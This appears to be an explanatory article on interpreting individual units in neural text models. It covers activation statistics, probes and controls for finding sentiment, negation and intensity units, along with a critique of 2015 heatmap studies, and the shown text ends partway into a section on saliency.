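# Per-unit activation statistics for sentiment, negation and intensity in neural sequence models

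## Units, activations, and how negation and intensifiers change sentiment

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a list of numbers and passes that list through one or more layers of arithmetic. Each position in such a list is a hidden unit, and its value for a given word or sentence is its activation. Researchers use per-unit activation statistics to compare these values across sentences that differ in a controlled way. For example, they might run "good", "not good" and "very good" through a network trained on film reviews, record every unit, and look for units whose activation changes with the sentiment, the presence of "not", or the strength of the wording. Researchers did this in 2015 with 60-unit classifiers and now do it with far larger language models.

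Sentiment is a convenient test case because counting positive and negative words fails on it. A program that relies only on these counts labels "not good" as positive. To classify the phrase correctly, a network has to combine the two words in its units.

Polarity is whether a word or sentence is positive or negative. Valence combines polarity and strength in one signed number. Taboada, Brooke and colleagues call this combination "semantic orientation" in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*. A negator, such as "not" or "never", weakens or reverses the valence of nearby words, and an intensifier, such as "very", strengthens it. A modifier is a negator, an intensifier, or any other word that changes how a network processes the words after it.

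### What a unit is in four architectures

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for a single output dimension of any network component, and list "unit", "feature" and "expert" as synonyms. But "neuron" now often means one particular part of a transformer, so "unit" is the safer general word.

A simple recurrent network goes through a sentence one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, give the update, which with their choice of squashing function is

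$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word, and $W$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1. A unit is one entry of $h_t$, so its new value depends on the current word and, through $W$, on the values of all the units after the previous word.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$:

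$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t l_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The LSTM computes the candidate value $l_t$ much as the simple network computes its update. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current word and the previous hidden state. If $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell holds its value across many words, which is how an LSTM could keep track of a "not" from several words back. Each unit has two activations, its cell value and its hidden state. When the output gate $o_t$ is near 0, the hidden state is near 0 even if the cell value is large, so anyone reporting an LSTM unit's activation has to say which of the two they measured.

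The units of a convolutional text classifier are filters, each a pattern of weights that spans a few adjacent words, say three. A filter slides along the sentence and computes one match score per window, with no running state carried between windows. Max-pooling then keeps only the highest score as the filter's activation for the whole sentence and discards its position. A filter three words wide can respond to "not very good" as a pattern but can't connect a "not" to an adjective six words later.

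A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer adds its output to this vector. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at its position and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation $a$. It then adds $a \cdot w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector learned in training. Many recent models multiply two such sums together, which lets the activation go strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Because an MLP neuron reads only its own position, it can respond to "good" differently after "not" only if an attention head has already brought information about "not" to the position of "good".

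### The activation at each word and after the last word

In a recurrent network, each unit produces one activation per word, so a five-word sentence gives five activations per unit. Li and colleagues' classifiers pass only the last hidden state, which represents the whole sentence, to the layer that outputs the sentiment label. Researchers can compare final states across phrases or follow a unit word by word, and Li and colleagues plotted both. For transformers, researchers usually replace the final state with the vector at the last token or at a special classification token, though some studies average over the words.

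A made-up recurrent network with three units shows how much can hang on this choice. Unit N goes to 1 at the word "not" and to 0 at every other word. Units A and B respond to the adjective, with $v = 1$ for "good" and $v = -1$ for "bad", and also to $n$, the value of N one word earlier:

$$A = \tanh(v - 4n), \qquad B = \tanh(-v - 4 + 4n)$$

The bare −4 is a bias, a constant that most practical networks add inside the squashing function. The sentiment score is A + B + 1.

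| Phrase | N after last word | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0.76 | −1.00 | 0.76 |
| bad | 0 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| not good | 0 | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| not bad | 0 | −1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Here, "not" pushes A to its floor, where the adjective hardly affects it, and frees B to respond to the adjective with the opposite sign. One unit couldn't do this in a single step because tanh preserves order, so whichever adjective gives the higher activation without "not" also gives the higher one after it. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) criticized plain networks that build sentence vectors up a parse tree on related grounds, because the input vectors interact only implicitly, through the squashing function. They added a term that multiplies the vectors together directly. LSTMs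 also use multiplication, in their gates.

Unit N has an activation of 0 after the last word of all four phrases, so a comparison of final states would miss it, even though the reversal depends on it. Tracking the units word by word would reveal N, but a unit that jumps at "not" may be responding to the word itself, as it might to "the" or "of", without changing the effect of the adjective that follows.

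### What "not" and "very" do to valence

The toy network reverses valence perfectly, but English negation does not. Older sentiment systems relied on one of two rules for how negation changes $s(w)$, the valence of a word or phrase $w$. The reversing rule sets $s(\text{not } w) = -s(w)$. The shifting rule moves the valence towards the opposite pole by a fixed amount $b$, so $s(\text{not } w) = s(w) - \text{sign}(s(w)) \cdot b$.

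Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, used human judgements to test whether negation reverses a word's sentiment or shifts it by a fixed amount. They showed people four terms at a time, asked which was the most positive and which the most negative, and converted the answers into scores from −1 to 1 for 3,207 words and phrases. Negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Neither rule fits well, partly because negators differ and partly because the same negator affects similar words differently. "Good" scores 0.556 and "never good" −0.542, which is almost exact reversal. "Easy" scores slightly higher than "good", yet "never easy" scores only −0.112. "Never better" scores 0.666, higher than "better", and is the only one of 265 negated positive words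 whose score rose. "Not" lowered positive words by 0.959 on average, which would put "not good" at about −0.40, whereas full reversal would give −0.556.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) collected 2,261 negated phrases from film reviews, with human valence scores between 0 and 1. On held-out phrases, random guessing missed the human score by 0.280 on average, a rule that reversed the sentiment by 0.148, and a rule that shifted it by a fixed amount by 0.145. Giving each negator separate constants for positive and negative phrases reduced the error only to 0.139, while a neural network that processed the words of the phrase reduced it to 0.110. A unit whose activation changed by the same amount at every "not" would therefore model negation poorly, and we shouldn't expect a network that handles negation well to contain only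 such units.

The effect is also asymmetric, in that "not good" is closer to "bad" than "not bad" is to "good". Linguists attribute this to markedness. In a pair of opposites, the unmarked member is the more common and neutral one, and it names the scale. Someone who asks "How good was the film?" assumes little about it, whereas someone who asks "How bad was it?" assumes that it was bad. Fraenkel and Schul (2008), in *The meaning of negated adjectives*, asked Hebrew speakers how closely a negated adjective resembled its opposite, from 0 (entirely different) to 20 (identical). For adjectives on a continuum, such as hot and cold, negating the unmarked member gave 11.26 and negating the marked one gave 10.26. For either-or pairs, such as dead and alive, the difference wasn't significant. A one-point difference on this scale is small, and it comes from only 31 people, but the gap between 0.926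 and 0.791 in the English ratings is in the same direction.

People also seem to arrive at the meaning of a negated adjective in stages. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked the mouse cursor as 78 participants rated phrases such as "not bad" and "really really good" along a scale. With negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the plain adjective's side, then turned towards the opposite side from about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. It never went as far as it did for the opposite adjective alone. A second group of 55, given no feedback on their answers, showed the same result.

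Intensifiers affect sentiment less predictably than in the textbook account, where "very" multiplies the valence of "good" by some number above one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested degree adverbs as a group, including softeners such as "fairly" as well as intensifiers. The average change was about 0.2 in either direction for positive words and less for negative ones. Of 435 phrases with positive words, the adverb made 106 noticeably more positive and 212 noticeably less positive. Only "highly" raised positive words consistently and by a significant amount, though "extremely" and "very very" made negative words more negative. "Certainly" strengthened "important" and weakened "hope". Researchers who use "very" to find intensity units are therefore looking for a much smaller signal than those who use "not" to find negation units, and any inconsistency they find may come partly from the language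 rather than the model.

Every modifier also has a scope, the stretch of text it acts on. In "not very good", "very" applies to "good" and "not" applies to "very good". "Not very" lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.961 on average, practically the same as "not" alone, so the ratings don't show that "not" has a larger effect when it has a stronger phrase to reverse. The two averages come from different sets of words, so this comparison is rough. Scope can also be long. In Socher and colleagues' example, "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", the negation reaches "intelligent" ten words later. A narrow convolutional filter can't cover that distance. A recurrent unit has to retain information across it, and a transformer needs an attention head that attends that far back.

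### Three sets of labelled text

The phrases that Zhu and colleagues used come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher and colleagues built from 11,855 sentences of film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. A parser split the sentences into 215,154 distinct phrases, which were shown in random order, and three people rated each one with a slider. Most studies sort the ratings into five classes from very negative to very positive, or drop the neutral sentences and use only positive and negative. Each phrase, such as "good" or "not good", has its own label, so researchers can check a network's predictions at every level of a sentence. Socher and colleagues also tested negation directly, on 21 positive sentences and their negated versions. A classifier based on word pairs got the reversal right 19% of the time, and the tree-structured network with the multiplying term got it right 71% of the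 time. For negated negative sentences, the test required only that the prediction become less negative, because a film that is "not terrible" need not be good.

The IMDB set holds 50,000 longer film reviews, half positive and half negative, with labels derived from the reviewers' star ratings. The Yelp sets label reviews of restaurants and other businesses the same way. In both, each label applies to the whole review, so the labels don't show what an individual "not" contributed.

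### Carrying information about negation and being used for it

If a unit's activation reliably differs between "good" and "not good", the unit carries information about negation, but the network may not use it to process negation. Sajjad and colleagues sort the field's methods roughly by this distinction. Comparing activations across a corpus, or training a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations), can show what a unit encodes. To learn whether the unit matters to the prediction, researchers intervene. In ablation, for example, they set the unit to zero or another fixed value and see whether the output changes.

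Even in the toy network, a unit can track negation without affecting the score. We can add a fourth unit, C, that copies N's activation on every sentence but has no weight leading to any other unit or to the score. No statistic computed from activations alone can distinguish C from N, and a probe would detect "not" equally well from either. But holding C at zero changes none of the four scores, while holding N at zero gives "not good" a score of 0.76, the same as "good".

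## Statistics for finding units that track polarity, negation and intensity

Researchers use activation statistics to shortlist units, then intervene on those units to see which ones the network uses. They start with a table that has one row per sentence and one column per unit, plus a label for each sentence, such as positive or negative. They can score the columns in several ways, which don't always rank the same units highest.

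### Differences in mean activation

The simplest score for unit $j$ is its mean activation on positive sentences minus its mean activation on negative ones:

$$D_j = \bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}$$

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked units by the absolute value of this difference. For properties with more than two values, they summed the absolute differences over all pairs of values. The method needs no training, only averaging and sorting.

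A raw difference depends on the unit's scale. A difference of 0.5 is large for a unit that normally varies by 0.1 and negligible for one that varies by 10. Researchers therefore often divide by the unit's standard deviation $s_j$, usually measured within each class and then pooled:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}}{s_j}$$

A value of 2 means that the class averages are two standard deviations apart. Measuring the gap in standard deviations matters most when comparing layers, because units in different layers have very different variances, as Sajjad and colleagues point out.

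However, dividing by the spread can put a nearly constant unit at the top of the list, even if its activation changes too little to affect anything downstream. It can also distort comparisons across training. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tracked 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, during a code model's training. The raw size of the model's response shrank for 148 of them, but the standardised size grew for 144 because the neurons' ordinary spread was also shrinking.

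Means also don't show the shape of the distribution. If a unit's activation is 0.9 on the 10% of positive sentences that contain "masterpiece" and 0 on all other sentences, its $D_j$ is 0.09. A unit whose activation is 0.09 higher on every positive sentence than on every negative one would have the same $D_j$.

### The accuracy of a single threshold

A threshold test asks how well one unit could do the whole classification. Researchers choose a cut-off $t$ and a direction $s$ (1 or −1) on training sentences, then count the correct answers on $M$ new ones, with $y_i = 1$ for positive sentences and $-1$ for negative:

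$$\text{accuracy}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s\,(a_{ij}-t)\,y_i > 0 \,\big]$$

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017) correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews using one of the 4,096 units in a network trained on product reviews.

Guessing is 50% accurate on this balanced set. Accuracy is misleading for negation, which is rarer. If 5% of sentences contain a negator, a threshold that labels every sentence "not negated" is 95% accurate. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) tested scoring measures by removing correct labels or adding wrong ones, either of which should lower the score. On two layers of an image classifier, accuracy never fell when correct labels were removed, and recall never fell when wrong ones were added. Correlation and cosine similarity fell in at least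 99% of cases in both tests.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used precision and recall together in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. For negation, precision is the share of sentences with unit activation above a threshold that contain a negator, and recall is the share of negated sentences with activation above that threshold. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something broader than negation, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as "not" but not "never".

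Even high precision and recall can mislead if the comparison sentences are too easy. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. The score didn't reflect this because a random sample of other text contains few headings. A test for negation units needs similar near misses among its non-negated sentences, such as ones with "only", "but" or "hard to".

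Thresholding also doesn't measure how far apart the classes are, so a unit that barely separates them scores the same 100% as one that separates them widely. One alternative is to fit a separate logistic regression to each unit and keep the unit with the highest likelihood, which is higher when correct predictions are more confident. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses this as a baseline for a model of tabular data. Neither method would find a unit whose activation is high for both "excellent" and "terrible" and low for "decent", at least when the labels are only positive and negative.

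### Ranking units by the weights of a probe

A probe can use all the units at once. Researchers fit a logistic regression to the activations with an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid a_i) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

As $\lambda$ grows, more weights become exactly zero, and researchers rank the remaining units by $|w_j|$. They should standardise the activations before fitting, because a unit with values twice as large needs only half the weight to have the same effect.

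L1 ranking tends to miss duplicates. If two units carry the same information, the probe may give one a large weight and the other none, so a zero weight isn't evidence that a unit is unselective. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the units already found and fitting again. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, spreads the weight over correlated units but leaves a long list of small weights.

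Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined the L1 and L2 penalties, known together as the elastic net. They recorded LSTM units in translation and language models on 20,000 sentences and trained probes to predict properties such as each word's part of speech. For each label, they ranked the units by absolute weight and listed the top units that together made up a few per cent of the total. They extended the list by raising that percentage step by step.

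The ranking was checked by setting all but the top or bottom 10% of units to zero in the probe's input. On English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy fell from 93.5% with all units to 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth. When a new probe was trained on each tenth, however, accuracy reached 89.1% with the top units and 80.6% with the bottom units, so the lowest-ranked units still carried most of the information the probe needed. Giving each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%, so information about context accounts for little of the original 93.5%.

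Antverg and Belinkov showed that a good probe can make a bad ranking of units look good. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property (such as tense or gender) and layer in multilingual BERT, a transformer with 768 units per layer. They ranked units in three ways, using the weights of a linear probe, a probe that assumes each unit's values follow a bell curve, and the difference in means. They then fed both kinds of probe the top units from each ranking, from its reverse and from a random order.

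In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings. In the others, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own ranking. The bell-curve probe was also better at learning arbitrary labels that the researchers had assigned to words, so its high accuracy came partly from memorising individual words, which helps explain these results.

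They then tested the rankings on the model's own predictions, without probes. They shifted the top-ranked units from their average for one value, such as singular, towards their average for another, such as plural, and counted how often the model predicted the same word in a different form. For number in Spanish at layer 12, this happened in 40% of predictions when they shifted 80 units from the mean-difference ranking, compared with 23% for 150 units from the linear probe's ranking and 16% for 140 units from the bell-curve ranking. For English tense at the same layer, the linear probe's ranking did better, with 51% for 60 units compared with 46% for 30 units from the mean-difference ranking. The mean-difference ranking usually came last in the probing tests, but in most cases it was the best at finding units that the model used. Shifting its units also caused more unrelated errors, which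 suggests that many of them have other functions too.

The better ranking method also depends on how many units are selected. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares L1 ranking with mean difference on concepts that tend to occur together. L1 works better for the smallest sets, but mean difference generally overtakes it somewhere between five and ten units. This favours the L1 probe for finding a single negation unit, but the comparison measures only how well the chosen units predict the concept, and Antverg and Belinkov showed that this test is incomplete.

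### Reading the sentences that activate a unit most

Researchers can also start from a unit and look for its meaning. They run a large collection of text through the model, sort the sentences or words by the unit's activation, and check what the top 20 or so have in common. This method needs no labels and can reveal properties that nobody thought to test.

Dalvi and colleagues found a unit in an English–French translation model whose top ten words were "no", "No", "not", "nothing", "nor", "neither", "or", "none", "whether" and "appeal". They described it as learning negation. Seven of the ten are negative, which is good evidence that the unit responds to negators, but we can't tell from the list whether the unit changes how the model translates the words that follow.

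The sentences that activate a unit most depend heavily on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the top sentences for neuron 221 in one dataset strongly suggested song titles, but the top sentences among 58,645 from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers this work, the neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. A unit that looks like a sentiment unit on film reviews therefore needs checking on other kinds of text.

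A unit's top examples can be misleading even when they come from a large corpus. Gurnee and colleagues examined a polysemantic neuron, which responds to many unrelated word sequences. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those would have missed the other sequences. It helps to average the unit's activation for every word in the vocabulary. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete, most of them turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. For units that can have negative activations, researchers also need to read the examples with the lowest values, where the opposite pole of a sentiment unit would appear.

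### Crossing polarity with negation

In ordinary text, sentences with "not" may well be negative in sentiment more often than sentences without it. If so, a sentiment unit could look like a negation unit on any of these statistics. Using sentences in which positive and negative adjectives appear equally often with and without a negator avoids this problem. A paired-sentence contrast compares two sentences that differ only in the word under study, and two such pairs make a two-by-two design.

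Let $a(p,n)$ be a unit's mean activation, where $p$ is the polarity of the adjective (+ or −) and $n$ is 1 with a negator and 0 without. The negation effect is the average change that the negator causes:

$$N = \tfrac12\,[\,a(+,1)+a(-,1)-a(+,0)-a(-,0)\,]$$

The interaction is half the change in the gap between positive and negative adjectives:

$$I = \tfrac12\,\{[\,a(+,1)-a(-,1)\,]-[\,a(+,0)-a(-,0)\,]\}$$

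All the activations in this table are invented.

| Unit | good | bad | not good | not bad | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word "not" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the adjective, ignores "not" | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses completely | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Follows composed sentiment | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

For the last unit, $N = \tfrac12(-0.4-0.1-0.6+0.6) = -0.25$. The difference in activation between the adjectives is 1.2 without "not" and −0.3 with it, so $I = \tfrac12(-0.3-1.2) = -0.75$. A unit that detects the word "not" has an $N$ of large magnitude, and a unit that follows the sentiment of the whole phrase has an $I$ of large magnitude.

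The last unit's $N$ isn't zero because "not" lowers "good" by 1.0 but raises "bad" by only 0.5. The average changes that Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured in English are asymmetric in the same way, and would give an $N$ of about −0.07 and an $I$ of about −0.86. We should therefore expect a unit that tracks sentiment well to have a small negation effect and a large interaction.

A large interaction doesn't prove that a unit reverses sentiment under negation. For example, a unit with activation $\tanh(v + 2n)$, where $v$ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad" and $n$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, only adds a signal for "not" to a signal for the adjective. Its activations are 0.76 for "good", −0.76 for "bad", 1.00 for "not good" and 0.76 for "not bad". Its $I$ is −0.64, close to the sentiment unit's −0.75, but only because tanh compresses the activations of the negated phrases near its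 upper limit. Researchers should therefore also check that the gap between the "good" and "bad" phrases changes sign under negation. It does for the sentiment unit (1.2 to −0.3) but not here (1.52 to 0.24), because "not good" still scores higher than "not bad".

Conversely, a network can reverse sentiment under negation even when no single unit does so alone, as in the toy network from the previous section. After the last word, unit A has an $N$ of −1 and an $I$ of −0.76, and unit B has an $N$ of 1 and the same $I$. Each looks like a mixture of word detector and sentiment unit. When the network adds them, the negation effects cancel and the interactions sum to −1.52, which is complete reversal. A search for single units with a pure interaction would find nothing, because each unit also has a negation effect.

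Several pairs of adjectives of different strengths are better than one pair, because they can distinguish between the two classic rules for negation. Doubling the adjectives' strength doubles a unit's interaction if the unit reverses valence, but leaves the interaction unchanged if the unit shifts valence by a fixed amount.

### Intensity and saturation

The same design works for "very". Suppose the sentiment unit in the table has activation 0.8 for "very good" and −0.8 for "very bad". The polarity gap then grows from 1.2 to 1.6, while the average over the two adjectives stays at 0.

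A unit that tracks strength regardless of sign might be at 0.5 for both "good" and "bad" and at 0.8 for both "very good" and "very bad". Its average over the two polarities rises by 0.3, but its polarity gap stays at 0, so a search based on polarity would not find it. A unit that only detects the word "very" would also show a higher average and an unchanged gap. To tell the two apart, researchers can compare "good" with "excellent" and "bad" with "terrible", where the stronger meaning comes from the adjective itself. They should also choose phrases that human raters found stronger, since "very" and similar adverbs often don't strengthen a word.

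Saturation can hide intensification even in a unit that responds to it. The tanh function flattens out near 1, so a unit whose value is already high has little room to rise. If "very" increased the input to tanh by a third, a unit at 0.60 for "good" would rise to 0.73 for "very good", but a unit at 0.95 would rise only to 0.985, which is about a quarter of the first increase. Researchers can avoid the problem by using milder adjectives, such as "decent", or by comparing the values before tanh, which in an LSTM are the cell values. Radford and colleagues applied tanh to their cell values before analysing them, which makes small differences between strong reviews harder to see.

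### Controls and false positives

"Not good" negates "good", but it also adds a word and moves the adjective one position later. It's better to compare "the film is not good" with "the film is also good", which has a roughly neutral word in the same place. Since every word has some effect of its own, it's safer to use several such words, such as "also", "still" and "now". Length can matter a great deal. Wilam flagged 49% of the neurons for Python's `for` statement as sensitive to prompt length, though the measuring procedure itself caused part of that.

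Researchers should use one set of adjectives and negators to find units and another to test them. If the sentences were split at random, "good" would appear in both halves, and a unit that responds only to "good" would pass the test. The number of different words also limits the evidence more than the number of sentences does. For example, 1,000 sentences made by putting ten adjectives in 100 sentence frames still test only ten adjectives.

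Testing many units produces false positives by chance. If a network has 4,096 units and none is selective, testing each at the 0.05 level gives about 205 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a unit's p-value must be at most about 0.000012. This nearly rules out false positives but misses weaker units. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05k/4096$, where $k$ is its place in the list, and accepts every unit up to that point. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted units should be false positives on average. Testing both $N$ and $I$ doubles the number of tests.

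Shuffling the labels corrects for multiple comparisons while accounting for correlations between units. Researchers randomly swap the "negated" and "not negated" labels within each pair of sentences, recompute every unit's score, and record the highest. After 1,000 rounds, they accept only units whose scores with the original labels exceed the 95th percentile of those highest scores.

Random units provide another baseline. Sajjad and colleagues describe studies that compare a classifier built on the selected units with one built on random units or on those ranked lowest. This comparison is fair only on new data, because the best of 4,096 units on the original sentences will beat a random one there by luck alone. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful baseline. Wilam trained probes to tell a Python construct from the same word used in other ways, and on the hidden units of an untrained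 model the probes had a median accuracy of 80.2%.

### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam's method combines many of these controls in one procedure. A calibrated concept profile lists, for every MLP neuron in a model, one number that measures the neuron's response to a concept in units of its ordinary variation.

For the concept of a `for` loop, Wilam generates three sets of code. One contains real `for` loops. Another contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment or a string. The last is ordinary code, which supplies each neuron's mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, measured separately for 20 kinds of position. Each activation $x$ becomes

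$$z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

and the neuron's entry in the profile is its mean $z$ on real loops minus its mean $z$ on the word in other roles. Everything else in the prompts, such as variable names and nesting, varies at rates taken from 253,398 Python files. Wilam generates the whole collection twice, and the distance between the two resulting profiles serves as the unit of noise.

Wilam applied this to 188 Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 MLP neurons. Each run used 720 prompts per construct in each of the first two sets. The profiles from the two runs had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means identical. For the 31 constructs with complete records, Wilam also shuffled the labels that marked which prompts contained the real construct. The real profile's size was at least 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles' sizes, with a median of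 10.7 times.

The neurons also affected the model's predictions. Wilam set to zero the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for a construct and measured the model's error where Python's grammar dictates the next token. For 14 of 16 constructs, at the end of the main phase of training, this raised the error more than zeroing as many random neurons. But 5% of this model is 7,373 neurons, so the method identifies a large population rather than a handful of specialised units.

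Changing the mix of prompts moved the typical profile by more than twice the noise unit, so a profile describes a concept in a particular mix of text. For eight compound statements, such as `if` and `while`, Wilam also failed to match the surrounding code between real constructs and other uses of the same word. The evidence comes from one model and one programming language.

Wilam argues that the method would carry over to natural language, given suitable lists of concepts and ways to identify a word's role. For negation, the comparison set might include phrases such as "not only good", where "not" leaves "good" positive. However, Wilam reads neuron activations at the first token of the construct, here "not". A left-to-right model hasn't processed the adjective at that point, so its activations are the same for "not good" and "not bad". To measure an interaction between "not" and the adjective,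 researchers would instead have to read activations at the adjective or later, and compute separate profiles for positive and negative adjectives.

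## Heatmaps of 60-unit sentiment classifiers (2015)

In 2015, Li and colleagues looked for negation and intensity in neural networks by plotting activations as coloured bars and comparing them by eye. Each network had only 60 units, so every unit fitted into one picture. Li and colleagues concluded that certain units mark negation in a "surprisingly localist" way, meaning that a few units carry the information rather than a pattern across all 60. They repeated this claim in the 2016 conference paper, but their evidence for it is thin.

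### The three classifiers

The classifiers were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, all trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The bidirectional LSTM joins the outputs of two LSTMs, one that processes the text from left to right and one that processes it from right to left. In "not good", the right-to-left LSTM processes "good" before "not".

The word vectors and the hidden layers had 60 dimensions. Li and colleagues treated every labelled phrase as a plain sequence of words, ignoring the treebank's parse trees. They also used dropout, setting a random tenth of the values to zero at each training step so that the network couldn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

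| Model | Accuracy, positive or negative | Accuracy, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.850 | 0.429 |
| LSTM | 0.870 | 0.469 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.878 | 0.488 |

These figures are for whole sentences. Li and colleagues gave no separate accuracy for negated phrases, so we don't know how often the networks got "not good" or "not bad" right.

### Reading the phrase heatmaps

Each row of a phrase heatmap represents one word, phrase or sentence, and each of the row's 60 vertical bars shows the activation of one unit after the last word. Red and blue mark opposite signs. To see what "not" does, a reader compares the rows for a phrase and its negated version and looks for bars that change colour.

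Li and colleagues saw a few units take stronger values after the intensifiers "a lot", "so much" and "incredibly". They found the negation patterns less clear, but some units still switched consistently between red and blue.

The position of the modifier complicates the intensity result. "A lot" and "so much" usually end a clause, so the final state may come immediately after the modifier, and a unit's activation could grow because the unit responds to the word "lot" or "much". "Incredibly" is better evidence because it usually comes before the word it strengthens. The heatmaps also show only the state after the last word, so they would miss a unit like N in the toy network.

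The colour changes under negation are harder to interpret. A classifier that labels "good" positive and "not good" negative must have different final states for the two, and any unit whose activation reflects the sentiment of the whole phrase may change sign. Such a unit is a polarity unit rather than a negation unit. We would therefore expect some bars to reverse in any classifier that labels these phrases correctly, whether or not it has units devoted to negation.

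### "Not bad" among the negative words

Li and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the phrases alongside some random words for comparison. t-SNE maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. "Not nice" and "not good" appeared among the negative words, and "not bad" was nearer the negative words than the positive ones.

They attributed the position of "not bad" to markedness and took it as a sign that the network had learned more than one fixed transformation for "not".

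However, a network that hasn't learned how negation works could produce the same plot. Suppose it gives "good" a value of 0.6, "bad" −0.6, and "not" −1 because "not" is more common in negative reviews. If it adds these values, "not good" gets −0.4 and "not bad" gets −1.6. Both scores are negative, and "not" lowers each by the same amount.

Human ratings also make the markedness explanation doubtful. The average rise of 0.791 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured for negated negative words would take a word from −0.6 to about 0.19, which is weakly positive. A network that groups "not bad" with the negative words may therefore be wrong. This is only a rough check, because the average covers many words and negators, and because t-SNE distorts distances. The classifier's own outputs for "bad" and "not bad" would have been more informative. If "not" made the second phrase less negative, we could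 rule out the additive explanation.

### Two clauses joined by "though"

To see how an LSTM combines clauses with opposite sentiment, Li and colleagues plotted its units word by word for two sentences with "though", one ending in "interesting" and the other in "boring". Below the two plots, they showed the absolute difference between the sentences for each unit at each word.

"Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP" considers two ways the network might handle "though". It might remember the word and give the second clause the same sentiment as the first, or the clauses might compete, with the stronger one winning. The difference between the two sentences shrank at their last words, "interesting" and "boring", which the paper interprets as support for competition. This is plausible because each last word opposes the sentiment of its sentence's first clause. But one pair of sentences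 can't show whether "though" itself had any effect. Testing that would require a comparison with the same clauses joined by "and".

A t-SNE plot of longer sentences also showed an asymmetry. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region, but sentences of the form "I hate X but ..." stayed close to "I hate X". Again, the asymmetry might be sensible, or "hate" might just be a much stronger word than "like".

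The word-by-word plots also showed that many units stayed close to zero, so two sentences with opposite sentiment differed in only a few units. Li and colleagues suggested that 60 dimensions may be more than this task needs, and noted that Socher and colleagues got their best results with word vectors of 25 to 35 dimensions. This also matters for the localist claim, because if only a few units are active, almost any change of wording will show up in only a few units.

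### First-derivative saliency

Activations don't reveal how much the classifier depends on them. For this, Li and colleagues borrowed a technique from image recognition and approximated the score for class $c$ by a linear function of the word vectors $e$:

$$S_c(e) \approx w(e)^{\top} e + b, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

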